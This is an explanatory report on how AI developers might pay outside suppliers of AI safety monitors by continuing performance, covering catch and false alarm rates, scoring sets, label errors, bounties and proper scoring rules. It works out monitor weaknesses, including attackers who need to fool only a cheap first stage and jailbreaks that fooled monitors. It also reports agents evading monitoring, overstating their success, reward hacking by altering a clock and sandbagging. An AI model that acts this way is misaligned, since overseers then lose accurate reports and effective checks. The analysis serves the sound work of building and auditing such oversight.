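# Paying outside suppliers for the continuing performance of AI safety monitors and classifiers

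## Outside monitors and how they are bought today

An AI safety monitor is a model that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that look harmful. AI developers use monitors to stop a chatbot from giving advice on weapons, for example, or to catch a software agent that is about to delete a company's database. A monitor that sorts single items into categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless", is called a classifier. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Developers can also buy a monitor from an outside firm. The developer (the buyer) and the firm (the supplier) then have to agree on a price for something whose value depends on how well it keeps working after the sale.

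### From transcript to flag

A monitor may read a single question from a user, a model's answer, a whole conversation or the model's written reasoning. It may also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to build a monitor. The simplest is to give an ordinary language model written instructions for judging whether a text is harmful. A developer can also train a language model for the job, which takes longer to set up but usually costs less per item. The cheapest option is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the activations of the model being monitored.

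Many monitors score each item and flag those at or above a threshold set by the buyer or the supplier. Depending on the stakes, the system may then block the answer, end the session or pass the item to a human reviewer. People tend to judge ambiguous cases better than current monitors do, but they work slowly, so the number of flags they can read in a day limits how low the threshold can be.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

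Two numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. The catch rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate (also called the false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case tends to raise both rates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a two-stage in-house monitor replaces the user's approval of each risky action. The quick first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had flagged. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%.

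Figures like these come from a scoring set, the labelled cases on which a buyer measures the performance it pays for. Anthropic was testing its own product and had no supplier to pay, but it still needed labelled cases, and these were much easier to find for false alarms than for misses. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It had only 52 real dangerous actions on which to measure misses, because an agent first had to attempt something dangerous and somebody had to notice. The monitor missed about nine of the 52, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, and the same monitor missed 5.7% of them. A supplier of this monitor would have looked much better if it were paid on the artificial cases than on the real ones.

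The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, varies widely with what counts as harm. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% and severely overstated their success in about another 2%. Serious attempts to build a weapon with a chatbot's help are presumably far rarer. When harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than catches, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may stop looking closely. Anthropic reports something similar with manual approval, where users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests.

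### Watcher, a monitor for sale

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, offers Watcher, one of the best documented outside monitors. It checks the actions of coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex before those actions run. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes three steps. Fixed rules first settle some actions, for instance by automatically allowing an agent to read a file. A cheap language model then screens the remaining actions, and a stronger, more expensive model makes the final decision on any that the cheap model refers to it. Out of 10,000 actions in Apollo's own traffic, the rules would settle about 5,500, about 600 would reach the stronger model, and fewer than 10 would be blocked.

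The models score each action from 1 to 10 according to how far it takes events out of the user's control. Formatting code scores 1, rewriting the history of a code branch that colleagues are using scores 7, and sending out the company's private code scores 10. By default, if an action scores 6 or above, Watcher either blocks it and gives the agent the reason or leaves the decision to the engineer.

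Apollo Research reports that the default version catches 92.9% of high-severity actions, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It adds 3–5% to the agent's cost and 6–8% to its running time. A cheaper version, Lite, catches 88.4% and adds 1–3% to the cost, but slows the agent slightly more.

Apollo produced all of these numbers itself. The accuracy test used 1,965 actions from 900 sessions, which Apollo made by inserting harmful steps into records of real work, some its own and some from a public collection. A researcher labelled more than 100 steps by hand, and Apollo checked language models against those labels before using them to score more cases. The cost figures come from 7,500 actions in Apollo's own coding sessions. Two features of the accuracy test would matter a great deal if payment depended on it. The catch rate covers only actions labelled 8 to 10 and the false alarm rate only those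 labelled 1 to 3, so neither includes the actions in between, which are the hardest to judge. Apollo also chose Watcher's models and thresholds by how well they did on its own evaluations. This is normal in product development, but scores on the cases used for tuning are usually higher than scores on new ones.

Watcher also shows how hard it can be to tell whose performance a buyer is paying for. At the time of the announcement, its screening model came from OpenAI and its final judge from Anthropic. Customers can swap in other models, rewrite the instructions and change the thresholds. If the catch rate drops after a customer makes such changes, the supplier can fairly argue that the product being tested is no longer the one it delivered.

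### What monitors cost to run

Whoever pays for a monitor's computing saves money by using less of it, so running costs matter when designing a contract. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes in-house models trained to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the share of ordinary conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000.

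*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tests cheaper alternatives to a separate filter model that adds about 25% to the cost of the main model. A linear probe adds almost nothing (the paper uses 0.1% as an illustration because the true figure is confidential), and it detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate model that adds 2%. Retraining only the last layer of the main model, at an illustrative cost of about 4%, did slightly better than the separate model that adds 25%.

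The largest savings came from putting a cheap monitor in front of an expensive one. If the first stage costs C₁ per item, the second costs C₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of harmless traffic, then

total cost per item = C₁ + f × C₂.

The formula can leave out harmful items because they are so rare. Suppose the second stage costs as much as the main model and the probe passes on 5% of traffic. The total is 0.1% for the probe plus 0.05 × 100% for the second stage, or 5.1% of the main model's cost, compared with 100% for the second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that such pairs could cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. They did not test the pairs against attackers who target the monitor directly, who would need to fool only the first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later production system with the same design, using a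 linear probe as its first stage.

Outside suppliers are at a disadvantage here because a probe needs the activations of the monitored model, which a developer has good reason not to share with another company. A supplier that sees only text has to run its own language models, as Watcher does. It can still save money by screening in stages, but it cannot reuse computation that the buyer's model has already done.

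### How suppliers charge

The basic version of Watcher is "Free during alpha", according to the technical guide, Apollo Research's *Watcher*. Anyone can install it, and teams that want to host the software themselves are invited to get in touch, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. The enterprise version has no published price. Teams that host Watcher themselves use their own accounts with the companies whose models do the scoring, so they pay for that computing directly.

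LangWatch, a broader platform for testing and observing AI agents, publishes its prices. It charges €29 a month for each core user seat and €5 for every 100,000 recorded events after the first 200,000, with an extra charge for storing data longer than 30 days. A customer with one seat and a million events a month would pay €69 before any storage charge. The bill would not depend on how many harmful sessions the software helped the customer find.

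Open-weight safeguards, whose trained parameters anyone can download, require no regular payment to a supplier. The Frontier Model Forum names Meta's Llama Guard, whose fourth version has 12 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma, whose models range from 2 to 27 billion. Users accept a licence and pay for their own computing and staff. No outside party has a contractual duty to keep the model effective as attacks change.

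Buyers today pay by the seat, by the event or at a privately negotiated price, or they pay the supplier nothing. No public example has turned up of an AI developer paying a monitor supplier according to measured, continuing performance. A search of the research literature found none, but this is weak evidence because commercial contracts are usually private and research papers seldom describe them. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI, but it concerns independent evaluation inside OpenAI.

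Payment by results is becoming more common elsewhere in the AI business. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), AI companies mostly charge by the token (the unit of text that a model processes) or by subscription, but several prominent ones now promote prices tied to outcomes. Both older methods are known to give sellers poor incentives, since charging by the token rewards wordy answers and charging by subscription rewards answers that cost little to produce. *Teaming Up with AI* predicts that in a market with few sellers, only customers with enough bargaining power to set their own terms will get outcome-based prices. A leading AI developer that buys from a small monitoring firm probably has that power.

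### A running example

The following numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. An AI developer runs agents that produce 1,000,000 transcripts a month, each the full record of one session. Of these, 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. An outside supplier's monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The buyer measures those rates on a scoring set of 400 harmful and 100,000 harmless cases.

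| | Harmful cases | Harmful and flagged | Harmless cases | Harmless but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of real traffic | 100 | 80 | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| Scoring set | 400 | 320 | 100,000 | 100 |

Each month the reviewers receive about 1,080 flags, of which 80, or roughly one in 13 or 14, are for harmful transcripts. Another 20 harmful transcripts go unflagged.

The scoring set contains harmful cases at about 40 times their natural rate, because a set with the natural mix would have only about ten. Even with 400 randomly drawn harmful cases, a monitor with a true catch rate of 80% will usually score anywhere between 76% and 84%. The false alarm rate, measured on 100,000 cases, will usually fall between 0.08% and 0.12%.

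The buyer also sets aside a performance fund of $100,000 a month, which it pays out according to how well the monitor does. That comes to 10 cents per transcript, or $1,250 for each real catch.

### What makes the contract difficult

The buyer can count the flags and have people check them, but it cannot count the 20 harmful transcripts that nobody flagged. It also cannot see whether the supplier's staff are collecting new kinds of attack, correcting bad labels or paying for a strong enough model. Economists call this moral hazard, the problem of paying for effort that the payer cannot observe.

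Apollo openly sells the two versions of Watcher as different products. A less scrupulous supplier, paid a flat fee and covering its own computing costs, could quietly move a customer from the better version to the cheaper one. If its versions differed as Watcher's do, its running costs might fall by half and the catch rate would drop by four or five percentage points, which in the running example means four or five more missed transcripts a month. The buyer would notice nothing except perhaps slightly fewer flags.

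Results can also change without any change in the supplier's effort. Apollo Research points out that Watcher improves automatically as the models inside it get better at judgement, so a supplier might be paid more because of another company's progress. A clever new attack could lower a monitor's catch rate even if its supplier had done everything right.

Paying a supplier according to its results on a scoring set gives it a reason to work, but also to find out what is in the set. A supplier that knows the 400 harmful cases can tune its monitor to them and raise its score without catching anything more in real traffic. Apollo Research's *Security* states that Watcher records whole conversations, including the agent's instructions and the results of its actions, and in the hosted version those records are stored on Apollo's servers. Under an arrangement like that, the supplier has a copy of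 any test case the buyer sends through the monitor.

Commercial pressure can also draw a supplier away from safety monitoring. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay by a member of Apollo, calls monitoring the most obvious candidate for a product that both earns money and improves safety, but concedes that nobody has yet verified this in practice. The essay also warns that a firm could build safety monitors, find that customers pay more to use them for measuring what AI systems can do, and shift its effort there. Tying payment to the catch rate would give the supplier a reason to keep working on safety monitoring, provided the measurement is sound.

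A single test before purchase would avoid some of these problems, but it would reveal little about the monitor's performance over the following year. Attackers adapt and developers release new models, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version. The buyer therefore has to measure and pay repeatedly, and each payment gives the supplier a hint about how its latest version did on the hidden cases. Replacing those cases takes time. At 80 confirmed catches a month, the buyer would need five months to collect 400 new harmful transcripts from its own traffic, and the monitor would already have caught all of them.

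## Which results to pay for

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor sorts correctly, is the most familiar measure of a classifier but a poor basis for payment. In the running example, 100 of the month's 1,000,000 transcripts are harmful, so a monitor that never flags anything sorts 999,900 correctly and is 99.99% accurate. The supplier's working monitor misses 20 harmful transcripts and raises about 1,000 false alarms, which makes it 99.90% accurate, so a buyer that paid for accuracy would pay more for the monitor that never flags anything.

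Adding harmful cases to the test puts the working monitor ahead of the silent one, but it doesn't fix the problem, because whoever chooses the mix of cases can still decide which monitor scores higher. On the scoring set of 400 harmful and 100,000 harmless cases, the working monitor is 99.82% accurate and the silent one is 99.60% accurate.

### Combining misses and false alarms

Paying for catch rate alone is no better, because a monitor can catch every harmful case by flagging everything. The buyer can instead fix the false alarm rate in the contract and pay for the catch rate at that level. The referee (whoever holds the test cases and runs the test) has the monitor score all 100,000 harmless cases and sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. The referee then counts how many of the 400 harmful cases score above the same threshold.

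The permitted false alarm rate should depend on how many flags people can read. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that its staff could cope with a 5% false alarm rate during an evaluation. In the running example, the same rate would send reviewers about 50,000 harmless transcripts a month. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of systems that detect cyberattacks, uses a limit of 10 false alarms a day instead of a percentage.

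A supplier paid only for reducing false alarms would be paid even if its model also threw out real attacks. In several of the set-ups tested in that study, a Gemini model removed false alerts raised by an earlier stage but also threw out real attacks, which cut the share of attacks detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In the set-up that the study recommends, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and threw out no real attacks.

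A fixed false alarm rate also requires finely graded scores. METR found that the monitors it tested rarely used the middle of a scale from 0 to 10. If 300 of the 100,000 harmless cases share the top score, no threshold gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%, because any threshold either flags all 300, for a rate of at least 0.3%, or flags nothing. The contract needs a rule for tied scores.

The area under the curve doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It is also the average catch rate over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is useless to a buyer. A monitor that caught nothing until its false alarm rate passed 0.1%, and everything after that, would be worthless in the running example but have an area of 0.999,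 because rates up to 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range. METR's best monitors scored 0.96 for one kind of misbehaviour and 0.91 for another, but at a 5% false alarm rate they caught 87% and 78% respectively.

A cost-weighted loss puts a price on each kind of error and adds up the bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind, which chose its thresholds by minimising

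loss = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights).

The weights were 5 for misses, 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 2 for false alarms on harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. These weights apply to rates. In the running example, one percentage point of the miss rate is one transcript, and one percentage point of the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is about 10,000 transcripts. A single miss would therefore count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic, even though the weight for those false alarms is ten times as large.

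The table applies the same ratio to a month of traffic, using invented prices of $5 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a miss.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Monthly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | 99.990% | $500,000 |
| Cautious | 60% | 0.01% | 99.986% | about $200,000 |
| Running example | 80% | 0.1% | 99.898% | about $105,000 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.010% | about $5,000,000 |

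Among the first three monitors, ranking by accuracy gives exactly the opposite order to ranking by cost.

A cost-weighted loss requires somebody to decide what a miss costs, and nobody has a good figure for an attempted weapon or a sabotaged experiment. It also assumes that the buyer can always buy more of the reviewers' time. At these prices, a supplier would gain by catching four more transcripts even if that added 3,000 false alarms and nearly quadrupled the reviewers' work. A fixed false alarm rate limits that work, but it gives the supplier no credit for staying below the limit. In *Dynamic Reasoning*, Gemini 4 detected 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and a model trained on labelled examples detected 54% with 2.2. Both were within the budget of 10, so a contract based on the catch rate would favour Gemini 4 even if the buyer preferred the system with fewer false alarms.

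For a monitor whose flags go to human reviewers, the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate is probably the better basis for payment, because reviewers have limited reading time and the buyer knows roughly how much. A cost-weighted loss makes more sense for a monitor that blocks actions automatically, where each false alarm irritates a user but no queue builds up. A buyer that receives probabilities instead of flags can also use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a supplier expects to earn most by reporting its true probabilities.

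### How many cases are enough

Any of these measures will vary by luck, because the scoring set is only a sample of the cases a monitor might meet. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 400, the square root is 0.02 and the margin is about four percentage points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many harmful transcripts, and a margin of one point would require about 6,100.

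Sampling noise is a serious limitation for a contract meant to detect slacking. If the buyer tests the monitor on 400 new harmful cases each month, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A quiet switch to a cheaper version that lowers the score by four or five points could easily go unnoticed. Running both versions on the same cases removes much of the noise, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference, but reusing cases gives the supplier more chances to learn them.

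Published tests are often much smaller. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four results for the monitor that checks its employees' coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, all 37 simple ones from the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of another 46, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include sabotage. The 91% result is consistent with a true catch rate between about 86% and 94%. The result on the five edited transcripts is very weak evidence, since a monitor with a true catch rate of 80% would catch all five about a third of the time.

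The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but test cases are often variants of one another. Suppose the 400 harmful cases are 40 attacks in ten versions each, and the results for versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The set then carries about as much information as 73 independent cases, and the margin grows from four points to nine. A contract should therefore set a minimum number of different attacks as well as a minimum number of transcripts.

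Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more cases because false alarms are rare. On 1,000 harmless cases, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag one on average, and more than a third of the time it would flag none. On 10,000 cases it would flag ten, give or take six, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. On 100,000 cases it would flag 100, give or take 20, which is enough for the buyer to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.15%.

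### How people make the labels, and how often they are wrong

People cannot carefully read 100,000 transcripts each month, so the buyer will probably take them from ordinary traffic and presume they are harmless. In the running example, about ten will be harmful. The supplier's monitor will flag about eight of these, and the referee will count them as false alarms. That raises the measured false alarm rate only from 0.1% to 0.108%, but the error is proportionally larger for a better monitor. If its true rate were 0.01%, it would raise ten false alarms and the referee would count 18.

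The repair only requires someone to read the hundred or so transcripts that the monitor flagged and remove the harmful ones. The buyer should not then use the removed transcripts to measure the catch rate, since the monitor flagged all of them.

The best public evidence on labelling comes from MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts that METR published for testing monitors. The transcripts come from 21 models and cover 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by cheating on the task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does worse than it can.

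METR found natural examples by searching old transcripts for suspicious scores and words such as "cheating" and "hack", and by using models to sort the transcripts. People then reviewed every example of reward hacking. This process produced only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and none of the most severe kinds of sandbagging. To fill the gap, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave in various ways and had another model delete mentions of those instructions from Sonnet's written reasoning. MALT has 1,505 of these prompted transcripts.

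People checked 1,014 of the transcripts labelled harmless, and another 8,229 are only presumed to be harmless. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed group, or about 490 transcripts, are mislabelled, so it tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed. If 6% of the 100,000 cases labelled harmless in the running example were actually harmful, even a perfect monitor would appear to have a false alarm rate of 6%, which is 60 times the contract's limit.

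The examples labelled harmful also tend to be too easy to catch, because searching by keyword or odd score mostly finds misbehaviour that is easy to notice, and agents told to misbehave often do so crudely. METR warns that its results may overstate how well monitors would do against agents that hide their intentions better. Even so, its monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time, and a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0.

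Deciding what counts as harmful also takes some judgement. METR labels a transcript by what the agent attempted, whether or not it succeeded, and acknowledges that attempts can be ambiguous. With money at stake, a supplier and a buyer will argue about such cases, so they should agree on written definitions before the first test.

### Paying for real catches

A buyer could avoid the scoring set by paying the running example's rate of $1,250 for each harmful transcript that the monitor finds in real traffic and a reviewer confirms. The buyer would then pay only for results it can see.

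Luck would strongly affect the payments. If harmful transcripts arrive independently, a monitor that averages 80 catches a month will usually make between 62 and 98, so the supplier's pay could vary by about $22,000 either way even if the supplier did the same work. Paying $1,250 for each percentage point of the catch rate on the scoring set would reduce that variation to about $5,000.

The most serious harms may be too rare to base payment on. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had scanned tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months and found no real case at the highest level of severity. A supplier paid only for finding such cases would have earned nothing, however good its monitor was. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems, and confirmed four incidents.

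A buyer that pays for less serious catches will pay for many that involve no real misuse. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in the same five months, and many came from the company's own staff testing it. Anthropic rescanned conversations that its contractors had held with the safeguards against biological weapons switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. A supplier paid per catch would want to count as many of these alerts as possible. It could also send harmful requests through the buyer's public chatbot and collect the money for catching them.

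A successful monitor would also reduce its supplier's income. If people learn that the monitor works, some will stop attempting what it catches, and the buyer will use each catch to correct its agents. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) examines this problem in a mathematical model of auditors who inspect AI companies for a government. In the model, bounties for catching unsafe companies fail. Companies behave safely when they face a thorough auditor, so the auditor earns no bounties and stops doing the expensive work.

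Bounties for software bugs do seem to work. Bova et al. say this differs from their model because a company offers such bounties voluntarily and suffers little when someone finds a flaw. An AI developer buying a monitor is in a similar position, so a bounty might do less harm here than in their model. But payments would still be noisy, and the supplier would still profit from planted incidents.

### Paying unless someone proves a miss

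Bova et al. propose Vigilant Incentives, the reverse of a bounty. The government pays every auditor a fixed amount and takes it back if the auditor fails to catch unsafe behaviour that it should have caught, so an auditor can earn money even when nothing goes wrong.

In the model, each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or lax. Thoroughness costs 1 unit and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax auditor catches nothing. The companies see this choice before deciding how to behave. With a payment of 1.2 units, the formulas in the paper give auditors these net earnings:

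| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Lax auditing pays better under the bounty whatever the companies do, while thorough auditing pays better under Vigilant Incentives only when companies adjust their behaviour to the auditor. Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. Thorough auditing became common where the risk made it worthwhile, but auditors became lax again once companies had become reliably safe. Turning 10% of the payment into a bounty did little damage, but turning 20% into one eliminated the benefit.

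If an AI developer adopted this rule, it would take the government's role, the supplier would take the auditor's, and the monitored people and agents would take the companies'. Those people and agents may not respond as the companies do. A user who probes a chatbot repeatedly can learn how good its monitor is, but a coding agent that misbehaves out of confusion will do so regardless of who is watching. In the agent's case, the scheme resembles the table's middle row, where careful work is unprofitable unless the reward is considerably larger.

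Another assumption in the model is that every miss is discovered. Suppose instead that each of the running example's 20 monthly misses has a 5% chance of discovery, and that a single discovery costs the supplier the whole month's payment. A diligent supplier would keep its payment in only 36% of months, compared with 28% for a supplier whose cheaper version missed 25. The diligent supplier would earn only about $8,000 a month more on average, which might not cover the cost of the better monitor.

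Many suppliers would refuse such terms, and Bova et al. recognise that auditors may not want a business that a single failure could ruin. The buyer can make the terms less harsh by counting only serious misses that were obvious from the transcript. It must also look for these misses itself, because the supplier has a strong incentive not to, and finding them can take a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic identified transcripts that its first review of the outside-access incidents had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident dating from January. Vigilant Incentives are therefore more useful alongside regular testing than in place of it, especially as the evidence for them comes entirely from a model.

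### What developers disclose about their monitors

Buyers considering any of these schemes have little public experience to draw on. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research centre GovAI, looks at monitors that read an agent's transcript after the agent has acted. GovAI knew of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about such monitoring, and concluded that outsiders could not judge from this information how well the whole process worked.

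Anthropic reported how often its monitor flagged artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a human reviewer. In February 2026 the monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A cheaper model filtered out common false alarms, another summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the filter. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious cases.

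GovAI recommends that developers publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of artificial attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It says the artificial attacks must resemble real ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, working inside Anthropic, found that basic jailbreaks, texts written to make a model disregard its instructions, reliably fooled the company's monitors even when the monitors were warned about the attack. So a catch rate of 91% on attacks that don't try to fool the monitor would be a poor guide to its performance against an agent that does.

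Later disclosures have not filled the gap. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors now raise about 100,000 flags a week, of which people review about 50. They also report that the company has not extensively tested the summaries or the human review. They propose measuring the share of deliberately inserted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

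That is the right measure of the buyer's safety, but a supplier should not be paid on it alone. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful transcripts, the buyer's filter keeps 90% of those and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive, the whole process catches about 65%. The supplier controls only the first figure. Responsibility for delays can be divided in the same way. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. A contract could fairly hold a supplier responsible for the first 15 minutes. The contract should also limit flags to the number the buyer can handle, or the supplier will earn money for catches that no one acts on.

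## Turning a monitor's probabilities into pay

A monitor can report the probability that a transcript is harmful instead of just flagging it. The buyer can then send the transcripts most likely to be harmful to reviewers first, and change its threshold without asking for a new model. But the supplier decides how to convert the monitor's raw scores into probabilities, and a badly chosen payment formula gives the supplier a reason to distort those probabilities.

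If the buyer deducts money in proportion to the gap between the reported probability and the truth, counting a harmful transcript as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the supplier can earn more by making its monitor overconfident. Suppose the supplier knows from its own tests that 80% of transcripts of a certain kind are harmful. If the monitor reports 0.8 for them, the gap is 0.2 for the harmful ones and 0.8 for the rest, which averages 0.32. If it reports 1, the gap is 0 for the harmful ones and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.2.

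Proper scoring rules avoid this flaw. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if any other report lowers it.

### The Brier and log scores

The two best-known strictly proper rules date from the early 1950s, when meteorologists wanted a way to judge weather forecasts. Let r be the reported probability of harm, and let x be 1 if the transcript is harmful and 0 if it is not. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, charges

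Brier loss = (x − r)².

The logarithmic rule charges

log loss = −ln(r) if the transcript is harmful, and −ln(1 − r) if it is harmless.

A short calculation shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. If the supplier believes that the probability of harm is p, its expected loss from reporting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The supplier's report does not affect the last term, p(1 − p). The term before it, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the supplier does best by reporting what it believes.

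With p = 0.8, reporting 0.8 honestly gives an expected loss of 0.16, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.20. The table compares the three formulas for the same supplier.

| Report | Expected gap | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | infinite |

The buyer can convert a loss into a payment by subtracting a set number of dollars per unit of loss from a fixed sum. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives general formulas for both rules that allow any fixed sum and any positive rate. Neither the sum nor the rate affects which report is best, but the rate determines how much more the supplier earns by improving its monitor.

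### Rare harms make the stakes small

If the buyer in the running example had correct labels for all 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, and paid 10 cents × (1 − Brier loss) for each, a perfect monitor would earn the whole $100,000 fund. A useless monitor that reported a probability of 0.01% every time would earn $99,990, so the supplier could gain at most $10 a month by improving on it.

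Using the scoring set of 400 harmful and 100,000 harmless transcripts puts only slightly more money at stake. If the buyer pays $100,000 × (1 − average Brier loss), the supplier of a monitor that always reports zero forfeits about $400. A better formula is $100,000 minus $250 for each unit of total Brier loss. That monitor's total loss is 400, so its supplier earns nothing, while the supplier of a perfect monitor still earns the full $100,000.

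The higher rate also means the supplier could owe money. If its monitor assigned a 100% probability of harm to 500 harmless transcripts, the supplier would lose $125,000, more than the whole fund. The buyer could treat a negative payment as zero, but then a supplier that expected a bad month would lose nothing by gambling on extreme probabilities. Requiring a deposit from the supplier to cover losses would be safer.

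The buyer should also fix the $250 rate before the test. The buyer might instead want to pay for a skill score, which measures how much of the gap between a simple reference forecast and a perfect one the monitor closes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, because their denominator depends on the outcomes. For the Brier version, the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

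### The right probability depends on the test

Harmful transcripts are about 40 times as common in the scoring set as in real traffic, so the same transcript has a different probability of harm in each. The conversion is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds in the scoring set = 40 × odds in real traffic.

Suppose one kind of transcript is harmful 20% of the time in real traffic but 91% of the time in the scoring set (odds of 0.25 and 10). A supplier paid on the scoring set will tune its monitor to report 91% for these transcripts, even though four in five of those the buyer sees in real traffic are harmless. This does no harm to a buyer that only reads from the top of the list, because the transcripts are still in the correct order, but a buyer that blocks everything above 50% will block far too many harmless transcripts.

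The referee can solve this by asking for real-traffic probabilities and converting them with the formula before scoring. The supplier then earns most by reporting the probability the buyer needs. This works only if the harmful cases in the set resemble those in real traffic and everyone agrees on the base rate. A wave of attacks that doubled the base rate would make the probabilities a supplier honestly reported last month too low.

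### Limiting the log penalty

The log rule punishes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. If a monitor gives a harmful transcript a one in 100,000 probability of being harmful, the Brier loss is almost 1 and the log loss is 11.5. If the reported probability is zero, the log loss is infinite. A buyer worried about disastrous misses might like that severity, but no supplier can pay an infinite penalty, and a single wrong label could ruin a supplier whose monitor was right.

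The safest way to limit the loss is to limit the reported probabilities: the referee can treat anything below 0.1% as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% as 99.9%, which keeps the loss on any case below 7. The scoring rule is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because a supplier has no reason to distinguish a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.001%. When harms are rare, the lower limit has to be well below the threshold at which the buyer acts.

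Capping the penalty itself is a mistake. Suppose the contract caps the log loss at 5 and the supplier believes that a transcript has a 1% chance of being harmful. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.056. A report of zero has an expected loss of 0.050 (a 1% chance of losing 5), so the supplier does better by reporting that harm is impossible. Insurance against large penalties could have a similar effect if the premium did not rise with the supplier's risk.

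### Paying for accuracy near the threshold

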